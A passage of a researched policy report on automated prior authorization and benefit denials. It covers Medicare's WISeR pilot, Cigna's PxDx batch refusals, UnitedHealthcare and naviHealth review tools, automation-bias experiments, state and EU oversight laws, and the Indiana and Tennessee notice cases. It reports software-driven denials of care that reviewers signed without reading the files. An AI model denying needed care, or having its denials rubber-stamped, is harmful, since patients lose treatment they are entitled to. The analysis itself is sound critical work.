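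The cost of resubmissions probably deters refusals more than appeals do, because a clinic can resubmit without treating the patient first. The example leaves resubmissions out, so a real company might keep less. But this deterrent only works if clinics persist. A large hospital with full-time paperwork staff may resubmit three times, while a small practice may give up after the first refusal, which lets the company keep its payment. Removal is a more serious threat than a 10 percent cut, but CMS has to be willing to remove a company and find a replacement.

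CMS also requires the companies to exempt reliable clinics from review. A clinic generally qualifies if it has made at least 10 requests and the company has approved at least 90 percent of them. This spares these clinics a lot of paperwork and costs the company little, because it earned almost nothing from reviewing their requests. But the company's own decisions determine who qualifies, so a clinic whose requests it often wrongly refuses will stay under review.

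### Contractors paid by cost

CMS pays the regional contractors that normally process traditional Medicare claims differently. It covers the cost of their reviews, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026), a legal decision from the federal audit office. They earn the same whether they approve or deny a claim, but they have little financial reason to look hard for waste or work efficiently.

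CMS has paid other contractors by results. Recovery Auditors keep a share of the overpayments they find, but they only review claims that Medicare has already paid. If they make a mistake, a clinic may have to fight for its money, but the patient has already had the treatment. WISeR uses a similar incentive before treatment, which seems to be the worst time to pay for refusals because a mistake can leave someone in pain.

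Paying contractors a fixed fee for each review would remove their incentive to refuse requests. CMS could then have independent clinicians review a random sample of approvals and refusals, without seeing the contractor's decisions, and reduce the fee by the same amount for a wrong approval as for a wrong refusal. The contractor would still have a reason to catch unnecessary procedures.

If CMS wants to keep sharing the savings, it could use its audits to estimate how many refusals were wrong and cancel payment for all of them. In the example, the company would lose payment for 260 wrong refusals (the 80 reversed on appeal and the 180 that nobody appealed), or $52,000 instead of $16,000. The audits would have to include refusals that nobody appealed, since most of the wrong ones are in that group.

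### What the released records show

Much of the public evidence on how CMS supervises the companies comes from a lawsuit that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed against CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes the first thousand or so pages, which EFF published in September. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health, which reviews requests in Washington, refused more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days.

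CMS had launched the pilot six months after announcing it. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the Ohio company, warned that its software wasn't fully tested. EFF found in the records that Innovaccer told CMS it would approve every request until the system was ready, even though it would be paid only for refusals. The payment formula therefore can't explain all the early problems, and some of them came from the rushed launch.

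CMS released more records in October, including letters it had sent to four of the six companies. The table is based on Hanson's account in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*.

| Company and state | Date of letter (2026) | Problem CMS raised | Company's written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 6 February | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days | Took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes |
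| Innovaccer, Ohio | 20 February | Online portal not working by the extended deadline of 5 February | None in the released records |
| Zyter, Arizona | 27 February | No decision letters sent to clinics or patients | Blamed a late start and technical faults, and said it was meeting deadlines by 28 February |
| Virtix Health, Washington | 17 March | Blank or incomplete decision letters, and a pattern of denials that raised questions | None in the released records |

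Zyter also said that its technical problems hadn't affected its clinical reviews. Even if that's true, a correct decision does little for a patient whose clinic never receives it. A blank letter also makes the right to unlimited resubmissions less useful, because the clinic doesn't know what evidence to add.

CMS told Innovaccer to submit a plan for correcting its failures and warned that it would withhold payments if the company missed the deadlines. It later required a plan from Virtix, which had missed the three-day limit on decisions, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that in April CMS postponed the planned reviews for two services, deep brain stimulation and a procedure to treat narrowing of the spine, to allow more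 time to prepare.

CMS deserves some credit for confronting the companies within weeks. But the letters released so far mostly concern delays, missing letters and a broken portal. These problems are easier to spot than wrong decisions, which a company can make even if it answers every request in three days.

In a June letter, members of Congress complained that CMS still hadn't released comprehensive data on the pilot (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). CMS should publish each company's refusal rate, response times and reversals every month, broken down by service. Clinics could then see whether a refusal was part of a pattern, and nobody would have to sue to find out that a company was refusing most requests.

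### What happened to patients

The released records don't show that the pilot caused patients to lose care they needed. The letters cover only the first three months and don't follow individual patients. The 20,000 refusals don't prove harm either, because CMS chose services it believed clinics were overusing, and the companies can refuse a request for missing paperwork. Some may also be repeat refusals of the same request.

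The evidence that patients had to wait is better. Hanson cites an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, in which hospitals said that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. The state's medical association reported that some practices couldn't get paid despite having valid approvals (WSMA, 2026). One clinician in Ohio described watching three patients cry while they waited for an answer about treatment for fractured vertebrae. People with bad experiences are more likely to fill in a feedback form, so these complaints can't show how common such delays were.

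Patients also lose time and money to delays. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours each way for a back injection every three months. In February he arrived to find that he now needed approval. He had to go home and come back about a month later, driving ten hours in total for one injection.

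In the first study of the pilot's effects, published in *JAMA* in October, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared health records from the six pilot states with records from the rest of the country. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarises the results for the first six months. Steroid injections fell by 7 percent in the pilot states but rose by 14 percent elsewhere. Other targeted services fell by 22 percent in the pilot states and 4 percent elsewhere. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, which suggests that the pilot caused the drop.

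The records weren't limited to Medicare patients, so they may understate the effect on the people the pilot covered. The effect also faded between the first and second quarters, perhaps because clinics learned what paperwork the companies wanted or because patients had procedures they had postponed.

The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* acknowledges that the study can't determine whether patients needed the care they didn't get. A 22 percent fall could mean that many people avoided pointless surgery, that many went without useful treatment, or some of both. It may also include patients whose doctors stopped suggesting a procedure because approval was too much trouble. Those patients would have no refusal to challenge and wouldn't appear in a count of wrong refusals.

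### The attempts to end the pilot

In May 2026, GAO concluded that the notice launching WISeR was a rule that CMS should have sent to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance, that taking part was voluntary and that Medicare's coverage criteria hadn't changed. GAO replied that clinics in the six states had little choice, because they had to either ask for approval or have their claims reviewed before payment, which had previously happened to only a small share of claims.

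GAO also found that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. The regional contractors still formally approve or deny each claim, but they have to follow the companies' decisions. GAO considered the companies' pay relevant too, because it could affect which claims Medicare pays. But GAO was assessing what the pilot might do, and it didn't find that the companies had wrongly refused care.

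The decision allowed opponents to seek repeal under the Congressional Review Act, which gives Congress a special procedure for cancelling agency rules. On 16 July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal resolution from Senator Ron Wyden. The vote followed party lines (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

Opposition has come from both parties. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have banned federal funding for WISeR and similar programmes in traditional Medicare. That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, so the next spending bill gives opponents another chance, according to Hanson. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January, and one of their House task forces has recommended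 ending the pilot. They would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

If Congress doesn't act, CMS plans to run the pilot until the end of 2031 and may extend it to more services and regions. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained listed cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. If cancer treatment were added under the current rules, a patient whose request the company refused would have to start treatment, and risk having to pay for it herself, before she could appeal.

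## Making human review able to change the outcome

Under WISeR, a clinician has to review a request before the company can refuse it on medical grounds. Most US insurers work under a similar rule, and many agencies present human sign-off as their main protection against bad automated decisions. But review protects the patient only if the reviewer can reach a different answer from the software. To do that, the reviewer needs the patient's file, time to read it, and the freedom to disagree without being penalized.

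### How Cigna refused claims in batches

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, has used a system called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis") for more than a decade. A team under Alan Muney listed the diagnoses for which Cigna considered certain tests and treatments necessary. When a bill arrives, the software checks the procedure and diagnosis codes against this list. If they match, Cigna pays. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, who signs the refusal.

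ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in 2023 that Cigna's medical directors signed claim refusals in batches without opening patients' files. According to internal documents, they refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in that time. A former Cigna doctor said submitting fifty refusals took about ten seconds.

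Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay because the test was "not medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though he would have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his records and reversed the decision. Few patients go that far over a few hundred dollars, and Cigna had estimated that only 5 percent would appeal a PxDx refusal.

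Muney said his group had built a system similar to PxDx at UnitedHealthcare, and industry sources told The Capitol Forum and ProPublica that other large insurers had such systems too.

### Cigna's reply and the cost of a real review

Cigna called the reporting a gross mischaracterization. It says PxDx applies to only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks, and that its refusals make up less than 1 percent of all Cigna's claims. The check happens after treatment, so no patient goes without care, and doctors in Cigna's network shouldn't bill patients for what Cigna won't pay. A doctor who used the wrong code can correct it and resubmit the claim. Cigna also says that the savings go to its clients and that its medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims.

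Some of this is persuasive, since paying a matching claim automatically helps everyone and doesn't require a doctor. But Cigna also says that medical directors review the claims that don't match, while Muney told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed them. The average of 1.2 seconds per claim supports Muney's account, since nobody can read a medical record that fast.

At that speed, one doctor could get through 300,000 refusals in 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of work. At ten minutes each, they would take 50,000 hours. A full-time reviewer works about 320 hours in two months, so Cigna would have needed about 156 reviewers.

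Whether that would be worth paying for depends on the cost of each review. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, a ten-minute review costs $25, and Cigna would still save money. But former executives put the cost of an ordinary refusal, in which a nurse and then a doctor review the claim, at a few hundred dollars. At that price it would be cheaper for Cigna to keep paying for the test, so PxDx made many of these refusals profitable by removing the review.

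When the codes don't match, Cigna's software could send the treating doctor a request for a missing diagnosis before anyone refuses the claim. This would cost less than hiring 156 doctors. It would catch simple coding mistakes, so Cigna's medical directors could review only the claims still in dispute.

### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Six patients sued Cigna over PxDx in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, starting in July 2023. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed much of the case. Judge Dale Drozd dismissed all the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. He also found that three of the six, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, had no standing to challenge PxDx because Cigna hadn't used it on their claims. A Cigna medical officer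 had sworn that the company sends a separate letter with every PxDx refusal and that none of the three had received one, and the patients had no evidence to the contrary.

The part that survived matters more for other insurers. The patients say their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that its medical directors did decide, using PxDx. Drozd held that Cigna couldn't reasonably read the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also reasoned that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a request can't oversee the software.

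Drozd had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so his ruling doesn't establish that Cigna did any of this. Cigna (2025) has since denied in its formal answer that PxDx is an "algorithm", though it admits using PxDx to determine whether some services are medically necessary. The label shouldn't matter much, because although PxDx is a fixed rule of the simplest kind, a doctor who signs its output without reading it adds no more judgement than one who does the same with a sophisticated AI model.

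Mealey's reported that the judge also let claims under California's unfair competition law continue. Those claims rely on a state rule that only a competent licensed clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary. The plaintiffs can't recover unpaid benefits through the surviving federal claim, but they could obtain an order changing how Cigna handles insurance claims.

By August 2026, only Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch remained as plaintiffs. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the lawyers were sharing witness interviews with a similar case in Connecticut. The lawyers proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 whether the two plaintiffs can represent other patients. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

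### UnitedHealthcare's review aids

Software can also influence reviewers who do open the file. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes two tools that a UnitedHealthcare committee considered in early 2021, shortly before the company's denial rate for post-acute care rose sharply.

A tool called Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization points the reviewer to the evidence in a patient's record that seems most important. In testing, it shortened reviews by six to ten minutes. Committee members asked whether it might introduce bias, and were told that the doctor or nurse still had to verify the evidence. According to the minutes, the tool is never a valid reason to approve or deny a case. But a reviewer who verifies only the highlighted pages can still miss a therapy note that would have changed the decision.

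The other tool sorted requests into those the company could approve automatically and those that needed a clinical review. In testing, the tool sped up handling. Clinicians still made the denials, but they denied more often when they used it. According to the minutes, the extra denials came from "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review", meaning evidence against the requested care. The committee tentatively approved the tool the following month.

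The company's explanation could be right, since a tired reviewer can overlook a reason to refuse as easily as a reason to approve. UnitedHealthcare could have tested it by giving a random sample of the extra denials to clinicians who didn't know what the tool or the first reviewer had concluded. If they also refused nearly all of them, that would mean the tool was catching mistakes, while approving a third would mean it was causing them.

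The subcommittee's figures don't show that either tool caused the later surge in denials. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled between 2019 and 2022, but its overall denial rate barely moved, from 7.3 to 7.6 percent. A tool that made reviewers stricter everywhere should have raised both. The cause is more likely something specific to post-acute care. During this period, UnitedHealthcare handed decisions about that care to its sister company naviHealth. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was 1.4 percent in 2019 and 12.6 percent in 2022, naviHealth's first full year making these decisions.

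The subcommittee recommended that CMS expand its rules to keep predictive tools from unduly influencing reviewers, even where the tools can only approve. This is sensible because when software approves the easy cases, reviewers know that it didn't approve any of the cases they receive, and they may start by looking for the reason why.

### Targets that make disagreement risky

Managers can also discourage reviewers from disagreeing with an algorithm. naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate the length of patients' stays. According to the Online Journalism Awards entry for an investigation by the health news site STAT, naviHealth set an overall target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the days the tool projected, and employees who didn't comply risked losing their jobs.

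Suppose a case manager's own patients had to meet that target, and the tool projected 1,500 days for them in total. She could exceed the projection by 15 days. One patient who needed two extra weeks after an infection would use up almost all of those days, and another slow recovery would put her job at risk.

UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to decide coverage. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. But STAT's reporters, Ross and Herman, obtained records of a patient for whom the tool had predicted a stay of 16.6 days. Two days before naviHealth denied payment, one of its medical directors cited that prediction in asserting that the patient no longer met Medicare's criteria. A doctor's use of the prediction as a reason to end coverage is hard to reconcile with the company's statement, though one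 file can't show how often this happened.

Speed targets can have a similar effect even when they aren't tied to an algorithm. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the experience of Debby Day, who reviewed cases at Cigna for nearly 15 years. She said that the files nurses sent her increasingly contained errors, such as the wrong body part or the wrong disease. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the error, which would almost certainly have led to a denial. Cigna tracked how long its doctors spent on each case, and Day said her bosses warned her in 2020 that she could be fired if she didn't work faster. She said some colleagues kept up by denying requests quickly.

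This is one former employee's account, but the incentive she describes is easy to understand. A doctor who approves a doubtful request may have to explain why they overruled the nurse, while a doctor who copies the nurse's reasons into a denial can move on to the next case.

### Experiments on people who check algorithms

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies require. He also thought the policies do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person supervising it. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that oversight works before they rely on it.

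The best evidence for the opposite view is *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), in which De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied staff at a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The staff saw a risk score when deciding which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and at first no one noticed. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though overruling some high scores required a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could tell when a score didn't fit that information.

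In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands, the first two with 605 and 904 participants and the third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants chose which teacher's contract a school shouldn't renew, with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants didn't show this pattern, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had just made them alert to discrimination.

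That study provides limited support for human oversight because it shows only that people don't trust algorithms more than they trust experts. They could still trust both too much. A reviewer who accepts nine out of ten bad recommendations does little to protect patients, even if she would also have accepted them from a colleague.

Experiments from 2025 mostly support Green:

- Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair.
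- Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose between job candidates. Without AI, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. With an AI that favoured one race, they favoured it too, in up to 90 percent of cases.
- Qazi, Ali and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with AI advice. All the doctors had training in using AI. Those who received wrong advice on three of the cases scored about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for those whose advice contained no planted errors.

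The doctors in Pakistan had the facts of each case, so access to the file can't be the only thing that protected the families in Allegheny County. The hotline staff had also used the score daily on real cases, and some of the faulty scores may have looked obviously wrong. Because the fault wasn't a controlled experiment, the wrong scores may have affected families whose situations were unusually clear.

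None of these experiments tested insurance reviewers, who may do better because they know the coverage rules, or worse because they have quotas. But the Cigna doctors in ProPublica's account lacked almost everything that could have helped the hotline staff, including records to compare with the software's output and time to think about it.

Feedback on how decisions turn out may also matter. In *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools for Healthcare Delivery*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) examined 31 American cases, drawn from lawsuits and reports of harm. When hospitals and clinics gave doctors a tool that worked badly, the doctors complained and the tool was usually dropped soon after. Insurers' tools tended to stay in use longer, often until patients sued. The sample is small and includes only cases that reached a court or the news. The difference is plausible, though, because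 a doctor soon finds out when a tool fails her own patients, while an insurer's reviewer may never hear what happened after a refusal.

### What the law requires of the reviewer

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting software refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician has to decide, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law covers reviews before, during and after treatment. It applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer can't avoid the law by arguing that its system isn't an algorithm.

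Other states have chosen different words, and the differences matter to a reviewer who signs in batches.

| Law | In force from | Requirement | Could an insurer defend batch sign-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | A clinician decides after considering the patient's history and circumstances | Not if the clinician never opens the file |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make an adverse decision, "wholly or partly" | Only by arguing that the doctor alone decides |
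| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | An AI-based algorithm may not be the sole basis for a refusal | Perhaps, by pointing to the signature or denying that the tool is AI |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director reviews each refusal individually and uses independent judgement | No |

Arizona's wording is the clearest because it describes what the doctor has to do. Nebraska's is the easiest to get around. Texas's may go too far if courts read it literally, since a tool that merely highlights a page could count as partly making the decision. None of the four laws sets a minimum review time or requires insurers to show that reviewers ever disagree with the software.

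The state laws also leave out many patients, because federal law limits what states can require of Medicare Advantage plans and of employers that pay claims themselves.

Federal officials have tried to override state AI laws more broadly. A 2025 budget bill would have banned states from enforcing them for ten years, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove the ban. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and called for federal legislation to replace them. The order can't repeal a state law by itself. State insurance laws have some extra protection because the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 generally preserves them unless Congress passes a law that specifically concerns insurance. Depending on its wording, a general federal AI law might therefore leave SB 1120 in place.

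Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking), disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties apply to benefits decisions from December 2027. They don't require anyone to review each refusal. The Act requires two people to confirm a match from some biometric identification systems, but it has no such rule for decisions to stop benefits.

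The GDPR offers more in an individual case. In their guidelines on Article 22, European data protection authorities say that human involvement must be meaningful, not just a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had made the decisions, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown their role was much more than symbolic. British law now uses the word "meaningful" too. Under this test, a Cigna-style batch signature would leave the decision solely automated, and the person affected could demand a real review.

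### Designing the review

An insurer or agency can make reviewers more independent by having them decide before they see the software's recommendation. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterward. This was true whether the AI was right or wrong, so the method also leads reviewers to reject some good advice. It also loses most of the time that a tool like UnitedHealthcare's saves. A plan could instead use it for a random tenth of proposed refusals. If the plan proposed 300,000 refusals and each review took ten minutes, this would take 5,000 hours instead of the 50,000 needed to review them all, and the plan would still learn how often an independent reviewer reaches a different answer.

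A minimum review time is simpler to enforce, but a reviewer can meet it by leaving a file open without reading it. It works better as a way to detect refusals made too quickly. If someone refuses fifty claims in ten seconds, the system should block the refusals and alert a supervisor. The plan should also log which documents the reviewer opened. Approvals don't need a minimum time, because a quick approval doesn't deprive anyone of care.

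Many managers look at how often reviewers overrule the software, but this figure can mislead. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 refusals and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 30 of those mistakes overrules the software 3 percent of the time, the same rate as a reviewer who catches every mistake when only 30 of the 1,000 refusals are wrong.

Planted errors can show whether a reviewer catches the software's mistakes. The health plan adds, say, 50 invented cases in which the software recommends refusal but the right answer is to approve. If the reviewer catches only 15, she is probably missing most of the real mistakes as well. Airport security services similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe et al., 2005) reported that people missed 7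 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. Reviewing 50 planted cases takes only about eight hours, plus the time senior clinicians spend writing them.

Employers should also drop targets for denials, and targets like naviHealth's that amount to the same thing. They still need a way to deal with a reviewer who spends two hours on every file, because other patients are waiting. They could judge quality with the same kind of random rechecks that would suit WISeR's contractors. Training needs the same scrutiny as targets. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals, the most expensive kind of post-acute care, rose by 54 percent between 2020 and 2022. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations links the rise to training sessions that stressed the cost of that care and suggested ways to explain denials, though the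 timing doesn't prove that the training caused the rise.

Agreeing with the software should take as much effort as disagreeing. If a refusal takes one click and an approval requires a written justification and a supervisor's consent, a reviewer with forty files left will refuse the doubtful ones. The plan could require reviewers to write two sentences about the particular patient for every refusal, which would take a minute or two if they had read the file.

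When a patient appeals, someone new should decide. Federal rules already require this for employer plans and Medicaid managed care, and the new reviewer can't be a subordinate of the first. But the new reviewer on van Terheyden's first appeal repeated the original mistake and gave a worse reason for it. The second reviewer should therefore start from the medical record and the coverage rule, and read the first refusal only after reaching a provisional decision. If 5 percent of 300,000 patients appealed and each appeal took half an hour, the reviews would take 7,500 hours.

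## Writing a denial notice that can be answered

Even a careful second reviewer can't do much for someone who doesn't know what evidence to send. Most people have to decide whether to appeal, and what to argue, from the denial letter alone, so it has to contain enough for them to find a mistake:

1. the decision and the date it takes effect
2. the rule applied, in plain words and with its section number
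3. the facts relied on, and where each came from
4. the fact that decided the case
5. what software did, and what a person did
6. the deadline for appealing, and what to do after missing it
7. how to keep the benefit in the meantime

US Medicaid regulations already require much of this, including specific reasons, the regulation that supports the decision, and an explanation of hearing rights and continued benefits. They don't require the agency to explain what its software did. Indiana and Tennessee automated their systems and then sent letters that fell well short of these rules.

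### Indiana's "failure to cooperate" letters

In 2006 Indiana hired a group of companies led by IBM to modernise its welfare offices, replacing much of the work of local caseworkers with call centres and computerised files. The state cancelled the contract in 2009 after widespread complaints.

Under the new system, applicants had an interview and received Form 2032, a checklist of the kinds of documents to send. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, reported that applicants had to send as many as 20 or 30 documents and that the agency rejected the application if even one was missing. The rejection letter contained a code and a stock phrase, such as "Failure to cooperate in verifying income". An applicant with 24 of 25 documents on file couldn't tell which one was missing, or whether the agency had lost it.

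Sheila Perdue, who has severe hearing loss, had received food stamps and Medicaid for several years when the agency told her to renew them by telephone. She couldn't hear the interviewer properly and asked to meet in person, but the interviewer refused. She took her papers to a help centre, got no assistance there, and filled in the forms as well as she could. Months later, according to the ACLU of Indiana, she learned that she would lose her benefits for failing to cooperate.

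In *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), the Indiana Supreme Court unanimously held that these letters violated due process. The codes gave the agency's conclusion, but a person needs the individual facts behind it to prepare a defence. The state argued that Form 2032 had already told people what to send, but the court replied that a form sent before the decision can't explain it. A phone number on the letter wasn't enough either, because under such a system "only the aggressive receive their due process right", as an earlier federal ruling had put it.

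The court also thought a proper explanation would be little burden, since an agency that has just refused someone already knows why. This is true if the agency uses a rule engine that records which check failed, but it may not be if the agency uses a prediction tool whose score nobody there can break down. An agency in that position shouldn't use the score to refuse people.

The court accepted, however, that a state can give less detail when the legislature changes a benefit for everyone, or when someone loses money through a miscalculation the agency didn't know about. It also held that Indiana could deny food stamps to people who failed to supply documents, even if they hadn't deliberately refused to. "Failure to cooperate" therefore remained a lawful reason for denial, as long as the letter explained what the person had failed to do. Perdue was entitled to reasonable help with her application,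 though not necessarily to her own caseworker.

The Indiana Supreme Court sent the case back to the trial court to decide what else the applicants should get. The state had already modified the system, but the ACLU's lawyer told the Indianapolis Business Journal that the problem persisted. The ACLU of Indiana credits the ruling with later changes to how the state handles applications.

### Tennessee's termination notices

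TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid programme, covered about 1.7 million people in 2023. In 2019 it launched an eligibility system built by the consultancy Deloitte. The software checks people against TennCare's rules and writes the letters, adding stock sentences to a template when specific conditions are met.

Michael Hill qualified through a category for adults who became disabled before the age of 22, which doesn't count their Social Security income. When TennCare moved his data to the new system, the software put him in a different category, counted too much of his income and found him over the limit. A letter in May 2019 told him that his income was too high for "the kind of TennCare Medicaid" he could get, without naming the kind. His sister, Kimberly Noe, had no reason to think his income had changed. A later letter said TennCare had considered him for different kinds of coverage, so she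 believed it had checked the right one. TennCare put him in the correct category in April 2020, eleven months after the first letter. If the first letter had named the category, a benefits adviser might have spotted the mistake in minutes.

Hill was one of 35 people who brought the class action *A.M.C. v. Smith*. In 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee ruled against TennCare on most of the questions about its letters and appeals.

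| What TennCare did | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| Cited a 95-page set of rules as the legal basis, in letters to more than 179,000 people | Unlawful, because the letter must cite the specific rule |
| Told people it had considered them for other kinds of coverage | Misleading, because the software couldn't reliably check several disability categories |
| Left out the right to appeal late for a good reason | Violated due process |
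| Left out the 90-day period for sending missing papers and getting coverage backdated | Violated due process |
| Closed appeals that it thought raised no "valid factual dispute" | Unlawful, because it denied people hearings they were owed |
| Refused to excuse a late appeal from someone who said the letter never came, unless there was more evidence | Violated due process |
| Didn't explain why a person failed to qualify under each of more than 40 categories | Enrollees hadn't shown that this was unlawful |

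TennCare argued that its plain-English explanations made up for the useless citation. The court held that people are entitled to both. This makes sense, since the explanation helps the enrollee and the citation lets a lawyer check whether the rule exists. TennCare also said it did not disclose the 90-day period because people might delay sending their papers, but it offered no credible evidence for this.

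The policy on factual disputes made the vague letters much more harmful. Carlissa Caudill, who has advanced lung disease, received Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal disability payment that automatically qualifies people for TennCare. The software missed this, and the questionnaire TennCare sent her didn't ask about it. When she appealed, TennCare wrote to ask what mistake she thought it had made, even though its denial letter hadn't revealed the error. It closed the appeal after deciding she hadn't given enough facts. She went two months without coverage and avoided treatment she couldn't afford.

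Between March 2019 and October 2022, TennCare received 88,604 timely appeals about terminations and renewals. It resolved 74,629 of them, or 84 percent, in the person's favour without a hearing. Not all of these were software errors. Some people probably sent in missing papers with their appeal, and federal pandemic rules stopped most terminations for much of that period. The share is still high, and people who didn't understand the letter well enough to appeal missed the chance to have their case resolved this way.

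TennCare fixed some of the problems during the lawsuit. It began citing specific rules in December 2022, and in September 2023 it added questions about past SSI payments to its forms. After the ruling, the judge sent the two sides to mediation over what the state would have to change, according to Selendy Gay (2024), a law firm that represented the enrollees. The enrollees had asked for reinstated coverage and proper notices, but no damages.

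TennCare's misleading assurance came from a template that printed the sentence in every letter. A safer template prints "We checked whether you qualify because of a disability" only when the system has recorded that it had the necessary data and completed the check.

### Specific reasons for refusing care

Since 1 January 2026, a CMS rule has required many insurers to give the doctor or hospital a specific reason whenever they deny prior authorization. The rule covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program and plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. CMS said the reason should be specific enough for the provider to understand the refusal and know how to resubmit the request or appeal, so "not medically necessary" is clearly not enough.

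Suppose Ruth's surgeon requests twenty-one days in a nursing facility and her plan approves ten. A specific denial notice would state that the plan covers the stay while she needs skilled therapy every day. It would add that the plan expects this need to end after ten days because a therapist's note of 6 May records her walking 50 metres with a frame. Her doctor could then send the note of 8 May, which records that she needed two people to help her on the stairs.

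The rule doesn't apply to drugs, most employer plans, or traditional Medicare, where one WISeR contractor sent blank or incomplete letters. Because the new duty is to inform the provider, older rules still determine what patients' own letters must contain. An insurer can also comply without disclosing that software proposed the ten days.

### What EU law requires companies to explain

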